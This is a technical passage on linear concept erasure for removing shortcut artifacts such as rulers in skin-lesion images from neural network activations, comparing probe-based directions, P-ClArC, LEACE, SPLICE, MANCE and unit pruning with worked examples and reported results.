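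Finally, the estimate may be wrong. A small set of artifact images gives a noisy average, and Delzer and Bender warn that core features and artifacts may be especially hard to separate when the data set is small. The traditional estimation method also has a flaw that more data doesn't fix.

### Why a ruler detector also uses the lesion

The traditional method takes the artifact direction from the weights of a probe, a simple classifier that detects the artifact, such as a ruler in a photo of a lesion. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the probe will often use features of the lesion too, even when the ruler's own features are enough to identify every ruler.

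The analysis assumes conditions that favour the probe. The activations separate cleanly into ruler features *r* and lesion features *l*, which stay fixed while the probe trains. The ruler features alone are enough to classify every training image correctly. Let *t* be 1 for images with a ruler and −1 for images without. The activations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no constant. The probe is trained to maximise its margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest image. Under mild conditions, ordinary logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

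Let u·r be the best probe that uses only ruler features, scaled so that t(u·r) is exactly 1 for the images nearest the boundary and more than 1 for all others. The one further assumption is that the lesion features happen to separate these nearest images by ruler status. So there is a direction *e*, of length one, for which t(e·l) is positive on each of them. The proof then tilts the probe by a small angle θ towards the lesion:

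cos θ (u·r) + ‖u‖ sin θ (e·l)

The tilted and original probes have weights of the same length, so the one with the larger minimum value of *t* times its score has the larger margin. For a nearest image, *t* times the score was 1 and is now cos θ + ‖u‖ sin θ · t(e·l). When θ is small, cos θ is only about θ²/2 below 1, while the second term grows in proportion to θ, so the total is greater than 1. An image further from the boundary started above 1 by some fixed amount, so a small enough tilt keeps it above 1 even if its lesion features point the wrong way. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the best ruler-only probe, so training will not settle on a ruler-only probe.

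Four invented photographs show how large the tilt can be.

| Photograph | Lesion activation | Ruler activation | Distance from boundary, ruler-only probe | Distance from boundary, best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with a ruler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Mole without a ruler | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Mole with a ruler | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Melanoma without a ruler | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1.41 |

The data are balanced, with one photograph in each group, and the ruler activation alone identifies every ruler. Yet the probe with the largest margin has the direction (0.71, 0.71), because the lesion agrees with the ruler in the two photographs that are hardest to classify by ruler. Projecting out this direction in the earlier example would erase the whole gap between melanomas and moles. So balancing the groups does not by itself keep a probe's direction from overlapping with the class direction.

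The assumption about the nearest images is sufficient for the tilt. Kumar and colleagues show that it is also necessary when the ruler feature is a single number.

They then apply the result to the older method that removes one probe direction after another. If the first probe uses both kinds of feature, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot undo this. Each projection generally shrinks the activations, and enough projections can destroy all the information.

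To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained text classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied. The classifiers could not have learned to use the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. In a synthetic task, where the classifier detected number words and the spurious feature was sentence length, accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. It fell sooner when the concept and the label were more strongly correlated in the data used for removal. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy also fell to guessing at every correlation above zero. Stopping the removal early did not reliably prevent harm. At one setting of the synthetic task, when accuracy had only begun to drop, adding the concept to a text or taking it out changed the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than it had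 before the removal.

These experiments applied many projections in a row, while P-ClArC removes one direction per artifact, so a single edit would do less damage than the total collapse seen here. The tilt of the first probe affects both methods.

### Classifier-based and pattern-based directions

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by reversing the regression. A classifier-based direction comes from predicting the artifact label from the activations, while a pattern-based direction comes from predicting each activation from the label. The pattern-based method is the noise-resistant one from the first section, and for a yes/no label it gives the difference between the two averages. In the four-photograph example, the average is (0, 2) with a ruler and (0, −2) without, so the method gives the correct direction, (0, 1).

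The classifier's direction differs from the artifact's true direction because the classifier also gives weight to activations that help it cancel noise. Suppose one activation equals the ruler signal plus the brightness of the photograph, and another equals the brightness alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding a ruler changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0). Projecting out (1, −1) would split the ruler's effect evenly between the two activations, and a head that adds them would respond to the ruler as before. Removing the wrong direction can therefore leave the shortcut in place as well as damage core features.

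Activation scale also affects a classifier-based direction. When Pahde and colleagues multiplied the artifact's activation by 1,000 in a two-dimensional simulation, the classifier needed less weight on it, and its direction turned away from the artifact. The pattern-based direction stayed correct.

In the same study, on three data sets with controlled artifacts, pattern-based directions matched the true ones better than classifier-based directions did at all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16. The classifier-based directions were better at detecting the artifact, so a developer who needs both a detector and a direction to remove should estimate them separately. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of edit, similarly found that on photographs of animals with misleading backgrounds, directions that separated the concepts perfectly did not necessarily give the largest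 gains in accuracy after removal.

Bareeva and colleagues made the same comparison for P-ClArC. They pasted artifacts into images and recorded how each image's activations changed. The alignment score is the average cosine similarity between these changes and the estimated direction. They also compared directions estimated from pairs of images with and without the pasted artifact to directions estimated from ordinary images in the data set. The table gives their results for ResNet18.

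| Artifact | Images used for the estimate | Classifier-based | Pattern-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box beside synthetic birds | Pairs with and without the artifact | 0.101 | 0.824 |
| Green box beside synthetic birds | Ordinary images | 0.042 | 0.563 |
| Light reflection on skin | Pairs with and without the artifact | 0.343 | 0.617 |
| Light reflection on skin | Ordinary images | 0.328 | 0.469 |

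Across three networks and four artifacts, the pattern-based direction scored higher in 21 of 24 comparisons. All three exceptions came from EfficientNet-B0 with directions estimated from ordinary skin images. In that network, both methods scored close to zero for band-aids and skin markers, so neither gave a usable direction.

At a cosine of 0.617, only about 38% (0.617²) of the squared length of a typical change lies along the estimated direction. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because a reflection changes photographs in different ways, so no single direction fits all of them.

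A more accurate estimate of the artifact direction can also do more harm to accuracy on clean images. Pahde and colleagues took a ResNet18 that had learned to treat a timestamp as evidence of melanoma and fine-tuned it with a penalty on sensitivity to the estimated direction. On images that all carried the timestamp, the pattern-based direction raised accuracy from 54% to 73%, while the classifier-based ones reached at most 60%. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based direction, and stayed at 82% or more with the classifier-based ones. Perhaps the network encoded the timestamp along directions that core features share, so the better estimate removed more of both. The experiment used fine-tuning, so projection might give different figures.

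### Artifact-free images along the artifact direction

P-ClArC assumes that artifact-free images do not vary along *v*. To check this for ResNet18, Bareeva and colleagues measured where 500 randomly chosen artifact-free images and all the images with the artifact fell along the pattern-based direction.

In the synthetic data, a third of the images of one bird species had a green box added and were relabelled as the other species. The network learned to associate the box with the second species. Images of the second species without the box then lay far along the "green box" direction. The network had apparently represented the box and the species' true features in overlapping directions, perhaps because both predicted the same label. Removing the box direction moved images of the second species towards the decision boundary, and some crossed it.

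In the skin photographs, pale skin and white patches lie far along the "reflection" direction, probably because they look somewhat like a bright reflection. Bareeva and colleagues point out that these features could matter for the diagnosis. Even if they don't, the edit changes the scores of patients with pale skin more than those of other patients.

A second synthetic bird dataset had ten species and ten artifacts, which were background objects that appeared only with the first species. Bareeva and colleagues report the cosine similarity between each artifact direction and the average feature direction of each species in EfficientNet-B0. Of the 100 values, 36 are above 0.5 or below −0.5, and the largest is 0.90. If correlation in the data were the only source of overlap, every artifact direction should have a positive similarity to the first species. Five of the ten have a negative one,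 and the value of 0.90 belongs to a different species. Much of the overlap must therefore come from how the network encodes the images or from errors in the estimated directions. Overlaps this large would be expected to cause heavy damage, and removing all ten directions reduced clean accuracy to roughly the level of guessing.

### Why cosine similarity is a weak predictor

The cosine similarity between the artifact direction and the class difference δ leaves out most of what determines the damage, including the head's weights, so a small value doesn't guarantee that the edit is safe. In the two-activation example, the direction (0.28, 0.96) always has a cosine of 0.28 with δ, but the loss depends on how much weight the head gives to the ruler activation.

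| Head's weight on the ruler activation | w·v | Gap before the edit | Gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 2 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 2 | 0.23 |

An imprecise projection therefore does the most harm to the models that rely most on the shortcut, which are also the ones that most need correction. With several classes, the head has one weight vector per class, and a prediction changes only if the edit moves the scores of two classes by different amounts. The effect then depends on the dot product of *v* and the difference between their weight vectors.

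Cosine similarity also ignores how far the inputs spread. Suppose 5% of artifact-free photographs show pale skin and lie 3 units along the reflection direction, while the rest lie at 0. If pale skin is equally common among melanomas and moles, the class averages do not differ along *v*, and the cosine with δ is zero. With *z* at 0.15 and w·v = 1, the edit still lowers the score of every pale-skin photograph by 2.85 and raises the other scores by 0.15. The model may start to miss melanomas on pale skin, which a cosine of zero would not predict.

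*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses a broader measure for steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a direction to change its behaviour. It defines collateral damage as the average squared change along all other meaningful feature directions. For a projection, this is the squared distance that the input moves, multiplied by the average squared overlap between *v* and the other features. The measure includes the spread of the data and more than one overlap, but it doesn't reflect which features the head uses unless the developer weights them accordingly. Replacing all the features with the head's weight vector gives the square of the score change derived above.

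The head after a given layer is often a small nonlinear network, and the effect of moving along *v* then depends on the starting point. The exact change in score is −v·(a − z) multiplied by the average sensitivity to *v* along the straight path from the old activations to the new ones. The scores of two images at the same distance along *v* can therefore change by different amounts, or in opposite directions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, scaling up a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar changed the network's prediction to cheetah, even though scaling does not change the activations' direction.

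### Tests of overlap against measured loss

No published study seems to have measured the overlap between artifact and class directions for many artifacts and compared it with the clean accuracy lost by projecting out each artifact direction. The closest evidence, from related kinds of edits, is mixed.

In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how overlap affects the damage from removing a whole class. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 broader categories, such as trees. For each class, they subtracted the part of a ResNet18's weights that their method attributes to that class, and measured the accuracy lost on the other 99. Classes in the same category as the removed class lost 0.80 percentage points on average, and classes in other categories lost almost nothing. Within a category, the loss rose steadily with overlap, measured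 as the cosine similarity between the average representations of the removed class and the other class. The losses may be small partly because the method uses the activations of the other classes to protect them, which P-ClArC does not do.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found almost no correlation between a steering direction's cosine similarity to the direction for refusing requests and its measured effect on refusals. The correlations in three language models were −0.085, −0.099 and −0.021, so the cosine explained at most about 1% of the variation. The paper measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of accuracy, and steering usually adds a direction instead of removing one. But it addressed the same question, whether the angle between two directions predicts how much changing one affects the other.

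Overlap was more informative in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which measured how strongly features extracted automatically from language models could steer the output. In the setting with the clearest result, features with a high cosine similarity to some other feature tended to steer the output less strongly (rank correlation −0.49). Whether two features tended to be active together added little information. The study also found that a feature's overlap mattered relative to that of others in the same set, since a larger set had much higher cosines throughout but showed the same pattern. A fixed cut-off, such as treating any cosine below 0.3 as safe, is therefore unlikely to carry over from one network to another.

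An accurate direction does not ensure a harmless edit either. On Bareeva and colleagues' synthetic birds, the pattern-based "green box" directions had similar alignment scores in three networks (0.78 to 0.86), but clean accuracy after P-ClArC ranged from 40% to 92%.

Given this evidence, a developer should use cosine similarity only to decide which artifacts to examine first. For a linear head, the formula −(w·v)(v·(a − z)) gives the exact change in score for every artifact-free validation image, and a prediction flips when this change moves the score across the threshold. For a nonlinear head, the developer can store the activations at the chosen layer, edit them, and rerun only the later layers. Either calculation takes little time. Listing the artifact-free images with the largest changes can also reveal groups for whom nobody had thought to measure accuracy separately, such as patients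 with pale skin.

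## Choosing a projection that preserves task information

If the calculated score changes on artifact-free images are too large, the developer can look for a gentler projection before giving up on the edit. Every projection that removes a single direction has the form

a − v uᵀ(a − z)

where u·v = 1. The vector *u* measures how far an input lies from *z*, and the input then moves back by that amount along *v*. P-ClArC uses the same vector for both jobs, which makes the projection orthogonal. A projection with a different *u* is oblique. It still erases every difference along *v*, but it moves each input by a different amount. The developer therefore has two choices to make, the direction *v* and the measuring vector *u*.

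### Training directions that do not overlap

Erogullari and colleagues change *v*. Instead of estimating each concept's direction on its own, they train the directions of many concepts together and minimize

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term is the usual error of a pattern-based estimate. The rows of *C* are the directions scaled to length one, so CCᵀ contains their cosine similarities, and the second term is zero when all the directions are orthogonal. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary directions. With a very large α, the directions are orthogonal but no longer correspond to the concepts. Another weight, β, strengthens the penalty for chosen pairs.

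To see when the penalty is too strong, they track how well each direction separates images with and without its concept, measured by AUC. On celebrity photographs and the image network VGG16, penalty weights α between 0.0001 and 1 gave essentially perfect right angles between directions and a slightly higher average AUC than no penalty. Larger values made the AUC drop sharply.

They then tested the directions in P-ClArC. They added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of the rest. They trained VGG16 on these photographs to recognise blond hair. The ordinary timestamp direction helped only slightly when every test image carried a timestamp, and it lowered accuracy on clean images considerably. The orthogonalized direction did well on both test sets.

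The box probably explains little of that clean-accuracy loss, because the clean test images contained no boxes. Blond hair is a likelier cause, since the timestamp was 80 times as common on blond people. The timestamp's direction was trained jointly with those of 40 other attributes, including "blond hair", so the penalty also pushed it away from the class the network had to recognise.

If the network encodes the artifact at an angle other than 90 degrees to the task direction, removing only a direction at right angles to the task leaves part of the shortcut in place. In the two-activation network whose head adds the border and ruler activations, suppose a ruler adds (1, 2) to the activations, and so 3 to the score. Removing (0, 1), which is at right angles to the border axis, keeps the gap between the average melanoma and the average mole at 2, but a ruler still adds 1 to the score, a third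 of its original effect.

### Estimating artifact and task directions together

An earlier method applies the same idea while estimating the directions. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) fits two linear classifiers together, one for the artifact label and one for the class, and requires their weight vectors to be orthogonal. Since either concept may occupy several directions, the method repeats the fit in two nested loops. The inner loop projects out the task direction it has just found and refits the pair until no task information remains, so the final artifact direction is orthogonal to all the task directions. The outer loop removes that artifact direction and starts again.

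Removal stops when a candidate direction fails either of two tests. The direction must predict the artifact better than always guessing the more common label would, and it must predict the artifact better than it predicts the class. The second test is included because Kumar and colleagues had found that the older method, which removes one probe direction after another, goes on to remove directions that mainly carry task information.

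Joint estimation beat the other removal methods on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and of celebrities, especially when the spurious correlation was strong. The researchers also trained BERT, a language model, on sentence pairs that never ended in "!!", so removing that feature should have changed nothing, and joint estimation was the only method that caused no loss of accuracy. On a BERT model trained with "!!" present, it did no better than the best alternatives. The researchers suspect that training had made the spurious and task concepts overlap, whereas the method assumes they are separate.

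### LEACE

Changing *u* instead of *v* starts from a definition of successful removal. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) calls a concept linearly guarded when no linear predictor can guess it better than a constant can. It proves that this holds exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. Equal averages are enough because, for a convex loss, a linear predictor does at least as well when each input is replaced by the average of all inputs with the same concept value. If those averages are equal, the replaced inputs are all identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant.

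For a yes/no artifact, a projection therefore needs to remove only the difference between the two averages, which is the pattern-based direction. P-ClArC with a pattern-based direction already does this. The older iterative method removes far more. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions and a classifier still performed above chance, whereas their own method removed 17.

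The condition fixes *v* and leaves *u* free. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the *u* that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance. It does this in three steps:

1. It whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. It projects out the artifact direction orthogonally.
3. It reverses the whitening.

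For a yes/no artifact, the resulting *u* is proportional to the weights of the least-squares classifier that detects the artifact. LEACE therefore measures the artifact along the classifier's direction and moves the input along the pattern direction.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the gain with four points, which we can think of as four photographs. The first activation records brightness, 1 or −1. The second is the brightness plus a ruler signal, also 1 or −1. Only the second activation carries information about the ruler, so the orthogonal projection sets that activation to zero. LEACE instead uses the first activation to restore the brightness in the second.

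| Photograph | Activations | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, ruler | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Bright, no ruler | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Dark, ruler | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Dark, no ruler | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 1 |

Here *u* is (−1, 1), so LEACE subtracts the brightness from the second activation to isolate the ruler signal. LEACE normally centres the edit on the average of all inputs. If the developer instead uses the average ruler-free photograph, (0, −1), as *z*, the ruler-free photographs do not change, and each photograph with a ruler moves exactly onto its ruler-free counterpart. P-ClArC with the same *z* sets the second activation to −1 for every photograph, which alters both ruler-free photographs.

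The difference can be large in real networks. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models, using either LEACE or spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions. LLaMA 7B normally uses 0.69 bits to encode each byte of text. This rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than the 2.90 for a model that uses only word frequencies. SAL did more damage in all seven models, but it also omits LEACE's centring step, so the angle of the projection may not account for the whole gap.

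Unlike orthogonal projections, LEACE can lengthen activations. At some layers they grew until the model produced invalid numbers. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one until the total variance was no larger than before. Any such blend still prevents linear classifiers from recovering the concept.

### SPLICE

LEACE keeps the total change to the activations small, but it doesn't take the task into account, so it may change what the head needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLICE, a projection that removes the covariance between the activations and the artifact label while leaving the covariance between the activations and the task label exactly as it was. Among all projections that do both, SPLICE changes the activations least.

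For a yes/no task, the second condition means that the difference between the average melanoma and the average mole stays the same. In the formula above, *u* must therefore be at right angles to this class difference, δ. The two-activation network illustrates the benefit when a ruler adds (1, 2) and is equally common in both classes.

| Projection | Ruler's effect on the score | Gap between average melanoma and average mole |
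|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Orthogonal, removing (1, 2) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Orthogonal, removing (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| SPLICE, removing (1, 2) | 0 | 2 |

SPLICE subtracts half the ruler activation from the border activation and then sets the ruler activation to zero. This removes the shortcut and keeps the whole gap, whereas neither orthogonal projection does both.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that if a linear map keeps one direction exactly and deletes another at cosine similarity ρ, it must stretch some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99, and the map stretches noise as well as signal. At a cosine of 1 or −1, no such map exists. They also trained 30 small networks in which two features occupied opposite ends of one axis. Erasing one feature with LEACE raised the average squared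 error on the other from 0.020 to 0.044, about as much as projecting out the direction orthogonally (0.046).

### Why a refitted head may not care

Holstege and colleagues prove that the choice of *u* does not matter if the developer refits a linear head without regularization (a penalty on large weights). Two projections that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions on every input.

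Let P and Q be the two projections. Both remove the same directions, so P sends two inputs to the same point exactly when Q does. An invertible linear map F therefore turns the output of P into the output of Q. For any head weights θ on the output of P, the weights (F⁻¹)ᵀθ on the output of Q give the same score for every input, so the two heads can produce exactly the same set of predictions. If the training loss has a single minimum, both heads make the same predictions there.

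So a carefully chosen projection helps mainly when the head stays frozen or is refit with regularization. A frozen head cannot adapt to the changed activations. With a regularized refit, the choice of projection matters because the same predictions can require larger weights after one projection than after another. In the four-photograph example, suppose the head should return the brightness. After the orthogonal projection, this takes a weight of 1 on the first activation, so the squared weights sum to 1. After LEACE, the head can put a weight of ½ on each activation, so the squared weights sum to ½. The same penalty therefore shrinks the head more after the orthogonal projection.

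The theorem also needs a single best fit, which does not exist when there are fewer images than activations. The choice of projection therefore matters again when a developer refits the head on a few dozen images.

Holstege and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, where the task is to name the person's profession out of 28.

| Projection | Accuracy with frozen head | Accuracy with refitted head |
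|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31% | 81.55% |
| SAL (orthogonal) | 78.35% | 81.47% |
| LEACE | 81.07% | 81.62% |
| SPLICE | 81.11% | 81.64% |

With a frozen head, the orthogonal projection lowered accuracy by three points, while the oblique projections barely lowered it. Refitting the head eliminated this difference even though the refitted heads were regularized, perhaps because gender is only weakly related to most of the 28 professions.

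Refitting can also bring back some of the unwanted behaviour. In an earlier test on the same kind of biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and cut the typical gap between men and women in how often their professions were correctly recognised from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the head raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Linear guarding equalises a linear head's average scores for men and women, but not their error rates.

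### Results as task and concept become more correlated

SPLICE should help most when the task and the concept are hard to separate. To test this, Holstege and colleagues reduced the biographies task to predicting whether the person is a professor. They varied the share of people who were male professors or female non-professors from 50% to 90% in training, and kept it at 50% in testing. They refitted the head with a penalty tuned on validation data. As the share rose, SPLICE became more accurate than LEACE and SAL, both overall and on the worst group. A second experiment, where the task was to detect toxic online comments and the removed concept was their language, showed the same pattern.

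This is because the methods keep different amounts of the covariance between the activations and the profession label. At a share of 90%, LEACE kept 7% of the covariance's squared length, SAL kept 0.1% and SPLICE kept all of it. In repeats of the biography experiment with ever weaker penalties, the gap between the methods shrank to zero, as the theorem predicts.

Refitting the last layer of a language model usually takes too much compute, so that layer stays frozen. Holstege and colleagues gave three Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and recorded the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for plumber, low for nurse) and a factual score (high for waiter, low for waitress). They wanted to remove the influence of the stereotype score and keep that of the factual score. The table gives the factor by which a one-unit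 increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no influence.

| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
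| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three projections removed the stereotype's influence and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept the most factual influence in every model, but the factor for that influence rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3. Keeping a covariance fixed evidently does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same.

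This gap widens away from the last layer. When Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B in turn, the factual factor reached 78, five times the original. On a second task, where the model must work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to, SPLICE at the last layer gave the best accuracy in two of three models, but its performance fell as they edited more layers. They suggest that the task's 40 professions may create too many directions to protect. They also acknowledge that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers. Covariance with a label identifies activations that track the answer, but later layers may rely on others.

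### Erasing from skewed data

A head refitted without regularization depends only on which direction the developer removes, so the data used to estimate that direction matter more than the type of projection. Skewed data are a particular problem. Suppose a layer has two activations, a ruler signal *s* and a melanoma signal *t*, each with variance 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.8. Because *t* tends to rise with *s*, the average difference between images with and without a ruler is proportional to (1, 0.8). Any projection that prevents all linear predictors from detecting the ruler has to remove that direction, leaving only the combination *t* − 0.8*s*.

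This combination is uncorrelated with the ruler in the training data, but in a clinic where rulers no longer correlate with melanoma, it is lower whenever a ruler is present. The refitted head therefore treats a ruler as evidence against melanoma. SPLICE has the same problem, because it removes the same direction and only scales up what is left. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues saw this pattern with LEACE and two other removal methods on the bird photographs. The corrected models did much worse on landbirds on land, which were common in training, than on landbirds on water, which were rare.

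Estimating the direction from balanced groups or within one class avoids this. In the example, the direction becomes (1, 0), and removing it leaves *t* unchanged. A linear predictor could still guess whether a ruler is present in the skewed data, because melanomas have more rulers there. That is harmless if the aim is to stop the model from using a shortcut, but it matters if the aim is to hide a personal attribute such as gender.

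### Edits that stay close to natural data

All these projections are linear, and nonlinear predictors can often still detect the concept afterwards. This doesn't affect a linear head, but if the edit is made earlier in the model, the nonlinear layers after it could use what remains. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) warns that nonlinear edits may damage unrelated information, so it uses learned linear projections even against nonlinear predictors.

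Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, take a different approach. They suppose that natural inputs occupy only a thin, curved region of the activation space, and that an edit does less harm if it stays inside that region. For each input, MANCE

1. finds its nearest neighbours among unedited activations and computes the main directions in which they vary,
2. trains a small nonlinear network to detect the concept and finds the direction that most affects its output,
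3. keeps only the part of that direction that lies along the neighbours' variation, and
4. moves the input along it by at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

It repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the detector every eight.

Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models with three concepts each. They measured leakage as how far a newly trained nonlinear detector's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the majority label, and they capped how much each method could lower accuracy on a related control task. With a cap of three points, LEACE left 18.6 points of leakage on average. The strongest version of MANCE, which first applies LEACE and a second linear projection, left 0.0 and stayed within the cap in 37 of 39 cases. The same procedure without the restriction to natural directions left 9.8 points and stayed within the cap in 30 cases, which supports the idea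 that the restriction accounts for much of MANCE's advantage.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For methods that work in rounds, the researchers reported the best round within the limit as measured on the test data, while LEACE produces only one result. Correlated concepts also remained hard. When the researchers erased attributes from activations of celebrity photographs and checked the five other attributes most correlated with each, the strongest version kept the loss to one point for only 19 of 40 attributes. Fitting MANCE took about eight minutes, versus about four seconds for LEACE, and each new input needs a separate neighbour search.

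### Which projection to use

The main question is what happens to the head after the edit.

| Situation | Choice | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear head, one known task | SPLICE | Amplified noise when the directions overlap strongly |
| Frozen model with many tasks, or no task labels | LEACE | Loss of task information that correlates with the artifact |
| Refitted head, many images, little regularization | P-ClArC with a pattern-based direction | Errors in the direction, which no choice of *u* can repair |
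| Refitted head, few images or a strong penalty | SPLICE or LEACE, chosen by worst-group accuracy | Too few images to tell the methods apart |
| Edit before a nonlinear part of the network | LEACE, compared with P-ClArC | Activations that grow, and traces that later layers can still use |
| Nonlinear predictors must not recover the artifact | MANCE | Computing cost and strongly correlated concepts |

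For a skin classifier with a frozen linear head, a sensible order is to estimate the ruler direction from balanced groups, use the ruler-free average as *z*, and then compare P-ClArC, LEACE and SPLICE on ruler-free validation images. With an oblique projection, each score changes by −(w·v)(u·(a − z)), so the developer can compare the methods without retraining. Orthogonalized directions are worth adding when several known artifacts occur together and the developer has labels for all of them. If the ruler and melanoma directions are almost parallel even in balanced data, an orthogonal projection will remove most of the class difference and an oblique one will mostly amplify noise, so the developer needs a different kind of correction.

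## Deleting units instead of directions

A developer can also look for a neuron or channel that responds to rulers and switch it off, instead of estimating a direction. This is still a projection because, as Pahde and colleagues note, a single neuron can be written as a concept direction with a one in that neuron's position and zeros everywhere else. Projecting out this direction gives the unit the same value for every input, which erases everything it encoded, and leaves the other units unchanged.

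With a linear head, the earlier formula reduces to a score change of −wᵢ(aᵢ − zᵢ) when unit *i* is set to its artifact-free average zᵢ. Developers often set the unit to zero instead, which shifts every score by a further −wᵢzᵢ. That shift can push ruler-free photographs across the threshold even if the unit has the same value in all of them.

### One unit with two jobs

Suppose a ruler raises unit A and its neighbour B by 2 each, while a dark lesion border raises A by 2 and lowers B by 2. Both units average zero over ruler-free photographs, and the head computes 1.5A + 0.5B.

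| Edit | Effect of a ruler on the score | Effect of a dark border on the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Delete A | 1 | −1 |
| Delete B | 3 | 3 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 |
| Project out the ruler direction (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 2 |

Deleting A removes most of the ruler's effect, but a dark border now counts as evidence against melanoma. Deleting both units removes the border information altogether. The projection avoids both problems because rulers and dark borders affect the two units in different patterns.

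Such sharing occurs in real networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes an image network that uses the same feature to recognise mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat. Another network in the study has over a hundred neurons related to dogs, so deleting one would remove little of what the network encodes about dogs.

The more units an artifact affects, the more units the developer must delete to remove it. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate and has 100 units that each contribute 1% of the score gap between melanomas and moles, with independent noise of equal size. If the ruler affects one unit, deleting it lowers accuracy to 89.9%. If the ruler affects 40 units equally, deleting ten of them lowers accuracy to 88.8% and leaves three quarters of the ruler's effect in place. Deleting all 40 lowers accuracy to 84%, even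 if the developer resets the threshold.

### Choosing the units

The simplest method is to compare each unit's average activation on images with and without the artifact, and delete the units with a large difference. In skewed data this also picks out units that respond to the disease, just as the skew contaminates an estimated direction. At the earlier melanoma rates of 60% with a ruler and 10% without, a unit that averages 4 on melanomas and 0 on moles would differ by 2 between the two groups. With a cut-off of 1, the developer would delete it even though it doesn't respond to rulers. As with directions, comparing images within one class avoids this mistake.

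A unit can also respond to an artifact without having much effect on the prediction. Attention heads, which are unrelated to the classifier's head, gather information from different parts of an image. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied one that responds to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. Switching it off, which should have corrected the spurious images, changed the predicted label for 4.9% of them and 5.2% of the normal images.

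Choosing units by their contribution to the prediction, for example weight times activation, avoids units that the head doesn't use. Pahde and colleagues add that contributions are specific to a class, which helps when an artifact for one class is a valid feature for another. But in a good classifier the core features contribute most. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) deletes the most influential neurons in one layer, on the theory that they drive confident predictions that don't transfer to new domains, and reports better performance there. Applied to a skin classifier, the same rule might delete the border unit first. It would be safer to rank units by how much their contribution changes when someone adds a ruler to the same photograph.

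Estimated contributions can also be far off. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features of language models by the size of their coefficients in a simple classifier. At the median, the coefficient was more than 100 times the measured effect of nudging the feature. The developer should therefore delete the candidates and measure the result.

### Pruning what clean data leave idle

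Both criteria require images with the artifact, or at least suspicion of one. A developer who receives a model from someone else may have neither. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed weakening whatever a small set of trusted, artifact-free data leaves idle. They multiply the activation of each unit by

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

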